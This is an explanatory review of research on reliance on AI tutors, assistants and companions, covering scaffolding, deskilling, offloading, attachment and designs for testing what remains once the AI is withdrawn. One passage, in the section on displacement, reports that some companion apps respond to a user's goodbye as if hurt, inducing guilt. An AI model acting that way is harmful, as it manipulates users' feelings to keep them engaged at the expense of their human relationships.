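# Dependence on AI companions and assistants: telling support that fades from lasting reliance

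## What reliance on an AI is, and what it means for support to fade

People use AI systems to solve problems, to learn and to feel less alone. Some of that help builds an ability or emotional steadiness that lasts without the AI, while some improves performance or mood only while the AI is available. Education researchers made this distinction long before chatbots existed, and much of the vocabulary for discussing reliance on AI comes from them.

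Two hypothetical students start the same statistics course with the same AI assistant. In September, both paste in their homework problems and get back worked solutions with explanations. By December, one attempts each problem alone and asks only why a particular step went wrong, and by spring she mostly uses the assistant to check her answers. The other still pastes in whole problems. Both hand in good homework all year, and a transcript from one September evening would look the same for either. The difference shows in how the help changes over the months and in what each student can do when the assistant is down.

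Two people who turn to a chatbot after a divorce can diverge in much the same way. One talks to it nightly through the winter, then less and less as they sleep better and see friends again, while the other never cuts back. It is harder to say whether that second person is worse off than whether the student is.

### Scaffolding and its three marks

Help that is meant to become unnecessary is usually called scaffolding. The psychologists David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross introduced the term in a 1976 study of a tutor teaching children aged three to five to build a wooden pyramid puzzle. They described scaffolding as help that lets a child or novice reach a goal "which would be beyond his unassisted efforts". The tutor held the child's attention, simplified the task, pointed out the features that mattered, kept frustration in check and demonstrated solutions once the child was ready to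 recognize them. In *The Social and Technological Dimensions of Scaffolding and Related Theoretical Concepts*, Pea (2004), who was a doctoral student in Bruner's Oxford laboratory in those years, recalls that the group also studied mothers and babies playing peekaboo. He remarks that a parent who kept structuring a game after the child could manage it alone would seem strange.

*Scaffolding in teacher-student interaction* (2010), a review of a decade of later research, identifies three features of scaffolding: contingency, fading and transfer of responsibility. Contingency means the tutor adjusts the help to what the learner has just done, giving more after a failure and less after a success. Fading means the tutor gradually reduces help as the learner shows they can manage without it. This transfers responsibility to the learner, who takes over decisions the tutor used to make, such as what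 to try next and whether an answer looks right.

These marks define scaffolding but don't show whether it works. The classic evidence for contingency comes from a 1978 experiment in which Wood and two colleagues taught 32 children the puzzle in one of four ways, with eight children in each group. Hendrick's *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding* puts the advantage of contingent teaching at 3.25 to 5.69 standard deviations, which is too large to be believable for a teaching method. In *What it takes to tutor*, Smit, de Kleijn and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with 285 three-year-olds. Children who had received contingent instruction did no better on their own afterwards than children whose tutor had demonstrated, only talked, or mixed the two.

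In Utrecht University's *Different conclusions after replication of famous education research*, Smit argues that the effect of scaffolding depends on timing and dose in ways the simple rule leaves out, not that scaffolding is useless. She also told Hendrick that many of the three-year-olds lost attention, so older learners might respond differently. Still, the fact that a tutor or program gives more help after failure and less after success does not show that its learners end up more capable.

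A general AI assistant does not fade its help unless someone asks it to, which leaves the fading to the user. Neagu, Wong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* that developers train language models to be helpful by answering directly, whereas a scaffolding tutor would hold the answer back. They draw on older research that separates instrumental help-seeking, in which students ask for just enough help to stay in control of the task, from executive help-seeking, in which they outsource the task by asking for the answer. For example, asking why a step went wrong is instrumental, while pasting in the whole problem is executive.

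Chatbots built to scaffold learning need the user's cooperation. In nine datasets totalling 9,490 chats, students in real deployments took up a tutor's hints and questions less than standard benchmarks assume, and often pursued their own goals instead. That can be sensible, since someone who wants to check one formula does not need to be guided to discover it. But Pea observed of educational software in 2004 that learners who do not yet know how to structure a problem are badly placed to judge how much help to take. *Agentic AI and Pedagogical Best Practice* (Woollaston, Flanagan and colleagues, 2026) calls the question of when and how to withdraw support the "fading" problem, and notes that human teachers face it too.

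### What people do with a technology and what it leaves in them

*Partners in Cognition* (Salomon, Perkins and Globerson, 1991) distinguishes effects *with* a technology from effects *of* it. Effects with a technology occur while a person is working with it. Effects of a technology are what carries over when the person later works without it, a "cognitive residue". *Novel Constructivist Learning Environments and Novel Technologies* (Salomon, 1998) illustrates the difference with a metronome. A pianist plays more rhythmically while it ticks, but she may not come away with a better sense of rhythm.

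How much an AI helps someone while they are using it is a poor guide to how much better they will do later without it. A tutor that refuses to give answers may lower a student's homework mark but raise their later exam mark, while an assistant that gives them may do the reverse. Salomon and colleagues thought that both effects depend on how mindfully the person engages, which would explain how one statistics student could learn a lot from an assistant and another almost nothing from the same one.

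Good assisted work can also be mistaken for learning. Pea discusses Animal Landlord, a program students used to analyse videos of animal behaviour. The software required them to record observations separately from interpretations, so their work showed this scientific habit whether or not they had acquired it and would keep it up without the program. None of the articles he reviewed, one of which covered dozens of such systems, reported evidence on fading or on what learners could later do alone.

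He proposed to reserve the word "scaffolding" for support that fades. He preferred to call support that stays "distributed intelligence", meaning that the ability belongs to the person together with their tools, surroundings and collaborators. Not everyone in the field agreed that fading belongs in the definition of scaffolding, but the distinction is useful for AI. A program that students must keep using to keep performing is a permanent tool, whatever its makers call it, so it makes sense to ask whether it is a good one to have for life.

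### Reliance, dependence and lost skills

Reliance means using an AI for a task or a need, and the word implies neither harm nor benefit. A tenant who has a chatbot translate her landlord's letters relies on it. Dependence is reliance that a person cannot easily end without losing performance, wellbeing or control over their use. A copywriter is dependent if she goes back to writing her own drafts, starts missing deadlines and returns to the AI within a week. A man is also dependent if he resolves to stop talking to a chatbot at night and lies awake until he reopens the app.

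Research on decision support uses "over-reliance" to mean something other than dependence. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as following incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. By that definition, an accountant whose software is always right can never over-rely on it, even if she would be helpless without it.

UW School of Medicine and Public Health's *Questions on AI in education* (2026) defines deskilling as losing abilities and never-skilling as failing to develop them. A doctor is deskilled if, after ten years of letting software flag suspicious spots on scans, she has become worse at finding them herself. A medical student is never-skilled if she gets a ready-made diagnosis for every practice case and so never learns to reason her way to one. Natali (2025) attributes deskilling mainly to reduced practice and also describes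 "upskilling inhibition", in which people, especially trainees, lose the chance to build new or advanced skills.

The doctor's loss of skill is easier to spot than the student's failure to gain it. Anyone with old records can compare the doctor's unaided work today with her unaided work ten years ago. The student has no earlier level to measure against, so her deficit shows only when she is compared with a classmate who learned without the AI.

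### When lasting reliance is harmless

Much reliance never ends and doesn't trouble anyone. Nobody expects people with glasses or hearing aids to learn to do without them. Pea gives the examples of stairs, chairs and aeroplanes, which let people do what they could not do unaided, and of statistical software, which scientists use every day without anyone asking them to manage without it. He jokingly imagines a personal computer designed by educators who insisted that its help must fade until the user could do everything alone. He calls fading a "somewhat Puritanical concept" and asks why a tool should be faded at all if people can count on having it.

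The calculator is a closer parallel to AI than a chair is. In the 1960s, many people feared that calculators in schools would destroy basic mathematical skill. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* judges that those fears proved unfounded because education systems adapted, protecting students' core competencies while moving the emphasis toward higher-order reasoning. Calculators were harmless in part because schools kept teaching arithmetic, and someone has to make that choice again for each new tool.

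Pea's test is to weigh the risk of losing the support against the extra effort of learning to do without it. Lasting reliance on AI starts to matter when the tool may fail or become unavailable, when someone has to catch its errors, when the skill helps the person learn other skills, or when the person, on reflection, would not endorse the reliance.

A broken pair of glasses is only a nuisance, because any optician can replace it. An AI model usually belongs to one company, which can alter it, change its price or retire it. Learnlets' *knowing cognition* (2026) welcomes giving up mapbooks but says that being able to read one still helps when the GPS goes wrong. It argues that problems come when people depend on something "without recourse".

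The comparison with glasses and hearing aids is weakest when it comes to errors. Unlike a hearing aid, a language model sometimes makes things up, and what it makes up reads like the rest of its output, so users need enough skill of their own to notice. If relying on the model erodes that skill, or keeps a beginner from acquiring it, the user can't catch the model's errors.

Some skills matter mainly because later skills build on them. A pupil who never learns to multiply will struggle with algebra, even with a calculator always at hand. The physician Grover thinks some never-skilling in medicine is almost certain, and that it is inefficient to insist that doctors do a task manually when a safe automated method exists. He wants it decided in advance which skills doctors may let go and which they must keep at a baseline for safety.

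The last condition is personal, so outsiders cannot decide whether it has been met. One writer on Learnlets does not know his children's phone numbers and has given up coding, and he considers both fine because he is making the choice consciously. Someone who set out to learn Spanish but realizes a year later that they have used a translation app for every conversation has reason to complain, even if the app never made a mistake.

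### AI companions and how many people use them

An AI companion is an AI system that someone uses for friendship, romance or emotional support. Replika and Character.AI offer products for this purpose, but a general assistant such as ChatGPT is also a companion when someone uses it that way.

Scaffolding describes emotional support less well than it describes help with homework. A therapist generally works toward the day when the client no longer needs the sessions, but people do not expect a friend's support to fade. So a person who has talked to an AI companion every night for years might be relying on support that should have faded, or might have the sort of support that people reasonably keep for life. Telling the two apart requires knowing whether the AI has displaced human contact, how the person fares without it, and whether this is what they want. Studies of learning cannot answer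 those questions, because learning and loneliness are separate outcomes. A trial in which students learn less algebra with a chatbot at hand is not evidence about whether a companion relieves loneliness.

Such use is already common. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed a census-representative sample of 2,028 UK adults before a trial of conversations with AI. In the past year, 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support; 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Of these users, 68% had turned to general-purpose systems and only 5% to AI designed for companionship. Younger people were more likely to use AI this way. The odds fell by about 2% with each year of age, so a 60-year-old had a little over half the odds of a 30-year-old. Heavy users of AI in general were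 eleven times as likely to have used it for these purposes. Kirk and colleagues also cite reports of companion use as high as 70% among US teenagers.

The 33% figure is loose because it counts both a person who once asked ChatGPT for comfort after a quarrel and a person in love with a Replika character. Everyone in the sample had also joined a study that involved talking to an AI, which may have attracted people who were already curious. Dependence is more likely among the 4% who are daily users, about 80 people, though daily use is not in itself dependence. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a taxonomy of risks in AI companionship, treats potentially problematic reliance and the harm it may cause as separate things to measure, and holds that no single behaviour in a conversation establishes clinical dependence.

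## Why help can improve results without leaving ability behind

Research on memory helps explain how a student can hand in good homework all year and still not learn statistics. Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning Versus Performance*, use "performance" for what people can do during practice or right after it, and "learning" for the relatively permanent changes that let them recall and use the material later. Either can improve without the other, and some kinds of practice raise one while lowering the other.

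In a 1968 experiment from their review, people practised following a target with a joystick, some with another person physically guiding their movements. The guided group did better during training and on tests soon afterwards. Six weeks later the unguided group did better, and the guided group did no better than people who had only watched.

The same reversal occurs when people study a text. Roediger and Karpicke had people read a passage and then either reread it or try to recall it without feedback. Five minutes later, the rereaders remembered more. After two days and after a week, the people who had tried to recall the passage remembered more, even though they had initially recalled only about 70% of it and the rereaders had seen all of it twice.

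One explanation distinguishes a memory's retrieval strength, which is how easily it comes to mind now, from its storage strength, which is how firmly it connects to other things the person knows. Retrieving a memory builds storage strength, especially when the memory is hard to recall. Reading an answer already on the screen doesn't require that effort, so it should add little storage strength.

For AI, this theory predicts that people who were given answers will do well while they have the assistant, perhaps still do well a few minutes later, and then fall behind people who practised alone. If they scored just as well on new problems a month later, that would count against the theory. Poor scores immediately after the AI is removed are weaker evidence for the theory than they seem, and may have another cause, because in the memory experiments the easier kind of practice often leads to better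 scores at that point.

The theory also assumes that people never lose storage strength once they build it. If so, a doctor who has let software read her patients' scans for ten years should recover her old skill much faster than a student can first learn it.

Learners are poor judges of which methods help them learn. In one survey that Soderstrom and Bjork describe, 93% of students thought that studying something in one block worked better than spreading the study out, but a century of experiments has found the opposite. The participants in the passage experiment expected rereading to help them most a week later. A user's sense that an assistant is teaching her a lot is therefore weak evidence that it is.

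### Too much help and too little

Learners still need some help. Too much takes away the practice, but a student who gets too little may be stuck on the first line of a proof and not practise proofs at all. Researchers who build tutoring software call this the assistance dilemma.

VanLehn and colleagues (2007) cite a 1975 study by Wood and Middleton, in which young children learned most about assembling a puzzle from tutors who gave them just enough information to move forward. Three tutors showed the child the whole solution and asked the child to copy it, which Wood and Middleton called "disastrous". But three tutors is a small sample, and contingent teaching showed no advantage in the replication by Smit and colleagues described earlier.

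The dilemma is also hard to prove wrong, because it doesn't specify the right amount of help. Poor results can be explained as too much help if the assistant was generous, or too little if it was sparing. The dilemma becomes testable if someone first predicts, for example, that full solutions will help beginners and hold back students who can nearly manage alone. It would count against the dilemma if both groups were then tested without the AI and the full solutions had made no difference to either.

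### Handing over part of the task

People other than students also let something else do part of their thinking. Risko and Gilbert (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading*, define offloading as using physical action to reduce a task's mental demands. Examples include tilting your head to read sideways text and setting a phone reminder. Asking a chatbot to summarize a contract also offloads thinking, but more of it.

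People offload more when offloading is easier. Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021), in *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, used this to test how offloading affects memory. They had 172 students copy arrangements of 12 pictures on a tablet that never showed the original and the copy at the same time. Half of the students had to wait two seconds before each look back at the original. These students looked back less, held more in memory and did worse at the copying, but they remembered the arrangements better on a surprise test.

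In a second experiment, offloading still hurt memory when participants knew about the test and could choose how much to offload. But in a third, participants who had to offload as much as possible and knew a test was coming almost entirely avoided the loss. They may have used the mental capacity they saved to memorize the pictures.

Offloading theory predicts that people lose ability only in the part of a task they hand over, and that they lose less, or nothing, if they were also trying to learn that part. A student who has an AI format her bibliography should still be able to argue just as well without the AI. The theory would have failed if she had the AI write her arguments, never tried to learn from them, and still argued as well as her classmates afterwards.

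An aid can also change the method people use. In *Get the unbalance right*, Florean, Stragà and colleagues (2026) asked people to plan routes on maps, with or without markings that highlighted the places to visit. The markings let people more or less see a good route, whereas without them people had to keep the places in mind and plan a piece at a time. People who lost the markings slowed down by nearly two minutes on average, while people who gained them sped up by only about one. Florean and colleagues think the easy visual method interfered when people needed the harder one, and those with better working memory coped better with the switch.

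Interference from the old method could explain a drop in performance right after an AI is removed, even if no skill was lost. In that case, the drop should shrink as people get used to the slower method. If it lasted through weeks of ordinary practice, interference would be a poor explanation. The maps cannot show the effects of years of offloading, and Florean and colleagues describe worries about long-term harm as mainly speculative for now.

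### Giving up sooner

People may also do worse once help is removed because they stop trying. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* that people who had just lost an AI assistant tended to skip more problems than people who had never had one.

When an AI finishes tasks in seconds, a person comes to expect tasks to take less time, and ten minutes of unaided work starts to feel long. That makes her more likely to hand over the next task, which lowers her expectation further.

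The other is poor self-knowledge. People find out what they can do by struggling with a problem and seeing how it turns out. Someone who always gets the answer before trying never finds out, so she may give up on a problem she could have solved in another minute. This could also reinforce itself, since earlier research that Florean and colleagues review linked low confidence to more offloading.

Liu and colleagues recorded how often people solved and skipped problems, but researchers could better distinguish the two explanations by asking people about effort and confidence. If the reference point has shifted, former AI users should rate the same problem as more effortful than people who never had the AI, and the gap should close as they readjust. If former users instead misjudge their own ability, they should predict their scores less accurately, and showing them what they can do should make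 them persist longer. If they gave up early but rated the effort normally and predicted their scores well, neither explanation would account for their giving up.

The map experiment offers some support for the reference point. People who had lost the markings rated the unmarked maps as more difficult and effortful than people who had never had markings did. But they were also slower, so perhaps the task really was harder for them.

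### Why an answer and a prompt should have opposite effects

Suppose a student asks how to find the variance of a sum of two variables. One assistant gives her the formula with the numbers filled in. Another asks what she knows about whether the variables are independent, and waits for her answer. On almost every account above, the second assistant should leave her better able to solve such problems alone. The question makes her search her memory, leaves the reasoning to her, takes a realistic amount of time, and lets her find out whether she can do it. The filled-in formula does none of that, though it gets the homework done faster and more reliably.

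Her attempt can help even if it fails. Soderstrom and Bjork describe experiments in which people had to guess the partner of a word such as "whale" before seeing the correct one, "mammal". Nearly all of them guessed wrong, but they still remembered the pair better than people who had only read it. However, they were shown the right answer after guessing, which a tutor that only asks questions would not do.

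People can also learn from being given an answer. A student can learn from a solution, for example, if she works out why each step follows. In *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, Trattner (2026) cites an experiment on recommending exercise in which people did better on their own after AI explanations that contrasted one choice with another than after one-sided explanations. He also warns against equating more user action with more learning. Clicking through five hints counts as action, but in his account it matters whether the person performs, rehearses or picks up something she will need later.

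Help should leave more ability behind when it gets the learner to do the part of the task that she will later have to do alone, so hints should work better than answers only when they do this. If a trial randomly assigned people to receive answers or prompts, made sure that the prompted group actually tried, and found equal scores on new problems weeks later, most of the theories in this area would need revision. In Liu and colleagues' study, participants who asked for hints did better afterwards than those who asked for answers, but participants chose how to use the AI, and those who asked for hints may have been more motivated to begin with.

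### When the help is company

A test can show whether someone can still solve equations without an assistant, but there is no equivalent test for companionship. A man who misses an AI companion after it shuts down may not lack any ability, since people also miss friends who did them a great deal of good. Some uses of a companion are practice, such as rehearsing a difficult talk with a landlord, and one could check whether the real talk goes better. Comfort is not practice, and the theories about it come from research on addiction and attachment instead of memory.

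Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, review an idea first published in 1993. They hold that dopamine systems in the brain drive "wanting" for a drug or other reward but not "liking", the pleasure of having it. In some vulnerable people, drugs make these systems more sensitive for a long time, so craving grows without any increase in pleasure.

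Kirk and colleagues apply the distinction between wanting and liking to AI companions. In their trial, they asked people separately how much they enjoyed an AI and whether they wanted more of it. If the two diverge, a user should enjoy the conversations less over the weeks but still feel drawn to the next one. When she loses the companion, she should miss it more than her recent enjoyment would suggest. If she gets bored and stops using it, wanting and liking have fallen together and the theory does not describe her.

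If someone enjoys an AI companion less over time but grows more attached to it, that alone doesn't show a problem. Kirk and colleagues point out that excitement also fades in long human relationships, while healthy attachment deepens and continues to benefit people. The worrying case is someone who keeps wanting the companion even though she feels no better understood and is no less lonely.

The drug theory may not apply directly to chatbots. A questionnaire can show that people want something more than they like it, but not that their dopamine systems have changed. And if only some people are vulnerable, as Robinson and Berridge hold, a trial's average result could look harmless even if a few participants were in real difficulty.

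### Displacement or rehearsal

A companion might also affect a person's other relationships. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) starts from attachment theory, which psychologists developed to explain the bond between infants and caregivers. An attachment figure can be a safe haven, someone to turn to when upset, and a secure base, someone whose support gives a person the confidence to go out and do other things. In Salomon's terms, the comfort of a safe haven may be only an effect *with* the companion, but a secure base should leave an effect *of* the companion, which shows in how the person gets on with other people.

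The hopeful view is that companions act as a secure base. A shy teenager might try out a conversation with an AI, find that it goes all right, and talk to a classmate the next day. De Freitas cites a six-week study in which students who used a wellness companion came to feel more connected to their university than students without one. He also cites a survey in which 18% of teenagers said they used companions to practise social interaction, but this doesn't show that the practice worked. He considers the evidence for the secure base more tentative than the evidence for his other claims about attachment to AI.

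The opposing view is that AI companions displace human contact by taking up people's time and reducing their wish for company. The usual explanations are that a companion satisfies the need for contact, or that people come to prefer it to unpredictable humans. De Freitas adds caregiving as a third explanation. Some companion apps respond to a goodbye as if it hurt them, and a user who feels responsible for the AI may give it care that would otherwise have gone to a friend or parent. If he is right, then among users who seek the same amount of comfort from the AI, those who feel guiltier about leaving it should be more withdrawn from people.

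We can tell whether companions displace human contact or provide rehearsal for it by looking at how much users see other people. Sadness at losing a companion doesn't distinguish the two, since attachment theory predicts distress at the loss of any attachment figure. If companions are good rehearsal, users should see more of other people than similar people without a companion do, and should continue to after the companion is gone. If companions displace human contact, users should see less of other people while they have one. The effect afterwards is harder to predict, because users may spend the freed time with friends or find that their friends have stopped calling.

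Studies need to compare companion users with similar people who don't use AI, because loneliness can lead someone to a companion. De Freitas notes that the two strongest studies suggesting that companions displace human contact both lacked such a comparison group. Companions could also increase contact for some people and reduce it for others. If a teenager sees more of her classmates and a widower stops going to his card game, a study that averages them may find no change.

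## How to test what remains when the AI is taken away

To find out whether an AI's help has a lasting effect, researchers have to take the AI away and measure what people can do without it. Trattner has written a protocol for doing this in fact-checking, where people judge whether claims they meet online are true, but most of it would work just as well for algebra, programming or reading scans. His contribution is to specify which groups a study must compare, and when, before anyone can say that an AI taught people something or left them worse off. He does not claim to have invented delayed tests or the removal of tools.

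### Two differences that are easy to confuse

The epistemic transfer effect (ETE) is how much earlier practice with an AI changes how well people later perform without it. Calculating it requires specifying a comparator, which is what people would otherwise have done with the time.

ETE = later unassisted score after practice with AI − later unassisted score after the comparator

The tool-removal cost (TRC) is the difference that having the AI available now makes among people who all practised the same way.

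TRC = score now with the AI − score now without it

Researchers estimate an ETE by varying what people did earlier and then giving everyone the same test. They estimate a TRC by keeping people's history the same and varying whether the AI is on. Both are averages over a group. One person's ETE can't be observed directly, because the same person can't practise both with and without the AI from the same starting point.

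The name "tool-removal cost" is misleading, as Trattner acknowledges. A TRC of 30 points might mean that people have become helpless, or only that the AI is very good at the task. A translation app has a very large TRC for a tourist on her first morning in Seoul, before she has had time to learn or forget anything. The TRC can also be negative, if people follow bad advice from the AI.

Statisticians who study decision support have defined a measure similar to the ETE. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) defines the "skilling effect" as the outcome when someone who has had an algorithm's advice on every decision so far loses it, minus the outcome for someone who never had it.

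### From the baseline to the delayed test

Trattner's protocol begins with a baseline, in which everyone judges a set of claims without AI. Researchers then randomly assign people to one of four groups. In the answer-first group, the AI gives its verdict and explanation before the person has judged the claim. In the evidence-first group, people see the evidence and commit to a judgment before they get the same verdict and explanation. A third group practises on similar claims without AI, but with some feedback and otherwise the same resources. The fourth gets no extra practice and spends the same amount of time on something unrelated.

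A test in a statistics course could compare students who get worked solutions from an AI, students who must attempt each problem before the AI shows the solution, students who get an ordinary problem set with an answer key, and students who watch a film. The problem-set group shows how much students would have learned from the practice that the AI may replace. Comparing the AI groups with the film group shows whether practising with the AI was better than not practising.

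Even if the evidence-first group does best, the reason will be unclear. Its members saw the verdict later, but they probably also worked harder and may have felt that the judgement was more their own. Researchers would have to vary these factors separately to find out which mattered.

Straight after practice, the two AI groups take what Trattner calls a probe. They get more new claims, and the AI must be on for some and off for others at random. The TRC is the difference in accuracy between the claims with AI and those without. In a study of 552 US adults that Trattner ran with collaborators, the two groups that had practised with AI kept it for the first four claims of the probe and lost it for the last four. Accuracy was 19.4 points lower without the AI in one group and 27.7 points lower in the other. Trattner does not treat either figure as a TRC because the order was not random, so tiredness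 or learning from the first four claims may have affected accuracy on the last four.

As a side effect, the probe gives the AI groups extra advice just before the wait for the final test. Trattner's remedy is to let a random part of every group skip the probe and calculate the ETE from those people. That takes more participants, so a small study may do better to drop the probe and estimate only the ETE.

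The final test uses new claims and comes after, say, 7 to 14 days. Participants take it without the AI or anything equivalent. The researchers must state what else participants may use, since checking a claim with a search engine and judging it from memory are different abilities. They can also vary how new the claims are. Some might resemble the practice claims in subject and kind of evidence, while others need the same checking strategy in a different subject. Afterwards, the researchers tell everyone which claims were false. A test after a week or two cannot establish what happens over months, so Trattner recommends further tests for tools that people use repeatedly at school or work.

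The protocol suits a study with a clear beginning and end. Wang and Baiocchi propose a design for settings where people make decisions continually, such as doctors who work with an algorithm all day. Some doctors always have the algorithm's advice, some never have it, and others gain or lose it on randomly chosen dates. Researchers can then compare doctors who have just lost the advice with those who have never had it, at successive dates.

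A common alternative is to turn the advice on or off at random for each patient. Wang and Baiocchi show that this gives a biased estimate of the effect of full-time use when earlier advice changes later decisions, for example because a doctor comes to trust the algorithm too much. Only 51 of the 274 trials they reviewed dealt with such changes. Their own design needs more doctors to reach the same precision. It also assumes a fixed tool that makes one recommendation per decision, which rules out most chatbots, although Wang and Baiocchi think the same concepts apply.

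### How one tool can look like a loan and a gain

Trattner gives a hypothetical example. On the delayed test, people who practised with AI get 70% of the claims right, people who practised without it also get 70%, and people who had no extra practice get 60%. The TRC is 20 points. The ETE then has two values:

ETE against practice without AI = 70 − 70 = 0 points

ETE against no extra practice = 70 − 60 = +10 points

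Compared with ordinary practice, the tool adds 20 points while people have it, but later they do no better than if they had practised without it. Trattner calls this "verification on loan". Compared with no practice, the same tool has left people 10 points better off. A teacher who is thinking of replacing problem sets with AI sessions needs the comparison with ordinary practice, while a library that wants to offer the tool to visitors who would otherwise not practise needs the comparison with no practice.

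In this example, both kinds of practice beat no practice by the same amount, so people did learn something, although "on loan" suggests they didn't. If the AI group had scored 65% instead, it would have been 5 points below the ordinary-practice group and 5 points above the group that didn't practice, and either comparison would make an accurate headline.

Trattner combines the two quantities in a grid. The columns compare later unassisted scores with those of a named comparator (the ETE), and the rows show what the AI does for people now (the TRC).

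| | Later scores lower | Later scores equivalent | Later scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI helps now** | Help now, penalty later | On loan | Help now, gain later |
| **AI makes no real difference now** | Penalty later | No real difference now or later | Gain later |
| **AI does harm now** | Harm now, penalty later | Harm now only | Harm now, gain later |

The outcome in the bottom right cell is possible, though it looks odd. People could score lower while using an unreliable assistant and still learn to check things, if they find out afterwards where it misled them.

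Before collecting data, researchers have to choose the largest difference they will treat as no real difference, perhaps five percentage points. A result belongs in a cell only if its whole range of uncertainty fits there. Many results will fit in none, and Trattner wants researchers to report those as unresolved. He also concedes that nobody has yet shown that the cells predict anything useful about a tool.

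### Why assisted scores cannot show the change

The grid describes groups at one point in time. Tracking two people over a course, here with invented figures, shows why someone has to keep testing them without the AI.

| | First test | Second test | Third test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both users, with AI | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| User A, without AI | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| User A's gap | 40 points | 25 points | 10 points |
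| User B, without AI | 50% | 50% | 45% |
| User B's gap | 40 points | 40 points | 45 points |

Both users scored the same with the AI, but without it User A could now manage most of the course, while User B could do no more than at the start. User B's 5-point drop is weak evidence of a lost skill, since it is only one question on a 20-question test. It is more worrying that User B did not improve over a whole course.

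The gap can also shrink without any learning. If an update made the AI worse and User A's assisted score fell to 60% while her unassisted score stayed at 50%, the gap would shrink from 40 points to 10. Studies therefore need to report both scores. Even a real change in the gap does not show that the AI caused it, because User A might have learned from a good textbook.

Real-world gaps between performance with and without AI are even harder to interpret. In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) examined data on 181 university students who scored much higher on assignments, where they could use AI, than in supervised exams, where they could not. Fan concluded that the gap could not be attributed to AI, because the assignments and exams also differed in format, stakes and timing.

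### How withdrawal tests go wrong

Without a baseline, researchers can still compare randomly assigned groups, but they cannot tell whether anyone got better or worse than before. They also have difficulty checking that the groups are still alike after excluding some participants. Liu and colleagues had this problem in one experiment. In the next, they gave everyone a short pretest and excluded those who solved none of three simple fraction problems. The shares excluded were then similar, at 11.7% of the AI group and 12.9% of the others.

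Without a baseline, it is also easy to mistake missed practice for a lost skill. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* tested people on logic puzzles before and after a phase in which some could buy help from an AI.

All the groups in this 2026 study improved. People without AI gained 1.95 correct items a minute, those with expensive AI help gained 1.66, and those with cheap help gained 1.32. The differences are statistically weak, and even if they are real, they show smaller gains rather than a loss of skill. If the researchers had tested people only at the end, they could not have told whether a lower score in the cheap-help group meant that its members had declined or had only improved less.

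Wang and Baiocchi say that a negative value of their skilling effect suggests deskilling, but a junior doctor who improves more slowly than her unassisted colleagues also produces a negative value. The label matters because it affects the choice of remedy. *AI as Teammate* (2026), which is about medical training, recommends treating deskilling by bringing back the displaced practice, which assumes there is an old skill to revive.

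The choice of questions can bias a test. If the final test repeats questions from the practice phase, even reworded, people may remember the answers, which favours whichever group saw the most correct answers. But if the new questions are harder than the baseline ones, everyone will seem to have got worse. Trattner's solution is to rotate matched sets of questions, so that one person's baseline set is another person's final set.

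The timing of a test matters because performance just after practice is a poor guide to learning. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) says that gains "carry over" and avoids the word "learning" because its researchers tested people immediately, on questions about the task they had just done. Fan wants the main tests of skill to be delayed as well as unassisted, and to include unfamiliar problems.

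Perhaps the most common mistake is to read "no significant difference" as "no difference". In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people who had used a standard AI later held 0.25 more discs per game than people who had not, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.58 fewer to 1.09 more. If half a disc is the smallest difference that matters, the AI may have helped, but the interval is too wide to show whether it did. To claim equivalence at the usual standard, researchers need a 90% confidence interval that lies entirely within a margin they chose in advance. Trattner's study failed that test with a margin of five points, so he calls its comparison of the two AI groups inconclusive.

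People also drop out. Of the 105 people recruited for four weeks of sessions with an AI in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), 67 finished. Their unassisted accuracy fell by 6.8 points, with an interval from a 15.3-point fall to a 1.7-point rise. If the people who left were those who found the task hardest, the true fall was larger. The study also had no comparison group that went without AI, so even a clear fall could have come from boredom or harder items.

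Dropout biases results most when it differs between groups, because the people who remain are no longer randomly split. Equal dropout can also bias results, since an AI group might lose its weakest members while the other group loses its busiest. Trattner asks researchers to account for everyone they randomized and to show how much the result would change under different assumptions about the missing people. Long studies depend heavily on such assumptions. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, of whom 37.1% responded again about a year later, so its analysis statistically corrects for who returned.

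### Secret use of AI during the test

An unassisted score means little if people secretly used a chatbot. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, checked how often this happens on Prolific, a platform that recruits people for online studies. They matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users with 712,930 study submissions and found AI help in 1% of the submissions. Of those cases, 64% came from 21 people.

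That is reassuring for online research, but less so for withdrawal tests. About half of the affected submissions involved knowledge or reasoning, which is what these tests measure. People who used ChatGPT more each day were also more likely to use it in a study, and heavy users are the people researchers most want to assess for dependence. If the AI group cheats more than the others, its supposedly unassisted scores will be too high, and the test may miss a real penalty. Other designs can be biased in the opposite direction. Sehgal and colleagues cite one simulation in which AI use shrank an effect and another in which it inflated one.

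Asking people not to use AI helps. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), a polite request brought detected use on Prolific to zero. But *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) cites work with crowdworkers in which requests reduced AI use without ending it. The risk of losing payment offers little deterrent, since researchers approved all 60 submissions in which Sehgal and colleagues could confirm that people had used AI despite a ban. A supervised test is safer when the result matters.

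### When the AI was company

The two quantities also make sense for emotional support, though Trattner did not design them for it. The TRC would measure how much better people feel now with the companion than without it. The ETE would measure how they fare weeks after it is gone, compared with people who spent the same months differently, such as by joining a club, keeping a diary or doing nothing in particular.

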